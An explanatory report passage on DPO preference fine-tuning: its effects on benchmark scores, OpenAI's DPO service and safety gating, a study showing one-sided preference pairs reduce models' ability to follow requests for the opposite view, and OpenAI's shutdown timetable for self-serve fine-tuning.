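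DPO may have harmed results on easier problems. The MATH score fell by 2 points after DPO and recovered after reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues found the same pattern on GSM8K, where Think's accuracy fell from 92% to 85% after DPO and rose to 93% after reinforcement learning.

Scores by stage can't show how well the final model would have done without DPO. In the earlier Qwen3 experiments, adding a DPO stage before GRPO did not raise the final maths average. Those experiments used different pairs and starting models, so the DPO stage could still have affected Olmo 3's final scores.

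Developers are divided on whether reinforcement learning should replace preference training. The Olmo 3 developers write that most recent open reasoning-model projects left out preference tuning, with SmolLM3 as an exception. Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 were trained with DPO and then with reinforcement learning on checked answers. *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting training data, still lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as typical parts of a current recipe. Large commercial developers publish much less about their preference stages, so these examples may not represent them.

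### What OpenAI sold to its customers

OpenAI's customers could train on pairs without running any training code. They uploaded a file of pairs, chose a model and received a private fine-tuned version. OpenAI offered DPO for GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. It suggested using DPO for summaries that focus on the right things and chat messages with the right tone and style.

According to OpenAI, the service accepted only text, and each example had to be a one-turn conversation ending with the two alternative responses. Some of the agent experiments trained on alternative steps in the middle of a run, which customers could not do directly. The platform chose beta by default, but customers could set it between 0 and 2. OpenAI advised them to run SFT first.

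After training, OpenAI tested each model in 13 safety categories, including threats, hate, self-harm, sexual content, violence, illegal acts, propaganda and sensitive data. Each category had its own limit on failed tests, and a model that exceeded any limit could not be deployed.

Those tests would not catch most of the side effects found in the experiments. A model could pass all 13 even if training had made it less accurate at maths, more willing to make false promises or less varied in its responses. OpenAI told customers to run their own evaluations. It also scheduled its evaluation platform to close on November 30, 2026, about five weeks before the last customers lose access to training, so anyone who trains in that period needs another evaluation tool.

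### One-sided pairs and a low beta

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, used the service to test a side effect that matters for tone and opinion. They trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO on everyday dilemmas that have two reasonable answers, such as one that favours personal choice and one that favours the group. In each run, the preferred response always took the same side. For each of six cultural values, they trained separate models towards each side, at four settings of beta.

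They then asked each model new questions in two ways. With a neutral prompt, the model increasingly chose the side it had trained on, as the pairs intended. With an explicit instruction to answer from the opposite side, it also became less likely to comply. For the same amount of training, a lower beta made this worse. (The paper's own $\beta$ is the inverse of DPO's beta, so its high values correspond to low ones here.)

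The problem also appeared on topics that the researchers had kept out of training. It appeared in answers in the model's own words too, but later in training. Some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it.

Dierking and colleagues also got similar results with SFT and reinforcement learning, so the effect isn't specific to DPO. Refusal explained only a small share of the failures. In most cases the model could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view. Further training only on identifying the matching answer restored much of the lost ability and left most of the model's new default in place.

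OpenAI's friendly support agent was trained on pairs that were just as one-sided, with the friendly reply always preferred. Such a model might be harder to steer if a customer later asked for brief, formal replies. This is only a plausible risk, because Dierking and colleagues tested values rather than tone. A developer could check by asking the trained model for the opposite style.

### The closure of the service

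OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists the steps by which the company is ending fine-tuning:

| Date | Who can no longer start a training job |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | organizations that had never run one |
| July 2, 2026 | organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
| January 6, 2027 | all remaining customers |

Existing fine-tuned models keep working until OpenAI retires their base model. For DPO customers, GPT-4.1 nano and its fine-tuned versions shut down on October 23, 2026, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on January 14, 2027. A model trained on the last permitted day would work for about eight days.

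OpenAI is also withdrawing reinforcement fine-tuning, which it recommended for tasks with measurable answers. Fine-tuned versions of o4-mini, a reasoning model, were due to shut down on the same October date as GPT-4.1 nano.

*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the company's explanation from an email to developers. OpenAI wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones. It also said that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster," so it saw fewer uses that needed fine-tuning.

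This reason is plausible for the uses OpenAI had suggested for DPO. A customer who wants a friendly support agent could skip the training and prompt the model with the instruction that produced the chosen replies. Fine-tuning would still save the cost of sending a long instruction with every request, but that saving matters less as models become cheaper.

The argument is weaker for correct–incorrect pairs, because a prompt can ask for a correct answer but can't give a model a skill it lacks. The email also doesn't compare prompting with DPO, and a service can close because too few customers use it even if the method works. Sawers reports a similar account from Laurie Voss of Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems. Voss thinks a few companies with specialist teams are training models more than ever, while everyone else improves the prompts, tools and tests around a model.

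### Where the method remains available

Sawers reported in May 2026 that businesses could still fine-tune Google's Gemini models through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock, both managed services like OpenAI's. The article covers fine-tuning in general and does not mention DPO. Many fine-tuning services offer only SFT, so a customer would have to check whether either service accepts preference pairs.

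Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud and sets its own timetable. Microsoft (2026), a schedule from February 2026, before OpenAI announced the closure, allowed customers to train the GPT-4.1 models until the base models retire and to use the fine-tuned versions for another year. To qualify, customers had to start fine-tuning by March 31, 2026. This schedule, too, covers fine-tuning as a whole, and OpenAI's later decision may have changed it.

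Developers who use open models don't depend on any of these companies. They can download the weights, sample responses, label them and run DPO on their own or rented computers, as most of the researchers in the earlier sections did. They can also do things OpenAI's service did not offer, such as adding an imitation term to the loss or collecting new pairs as the model changes. But they have to provide the computing power and run their own safety tests.
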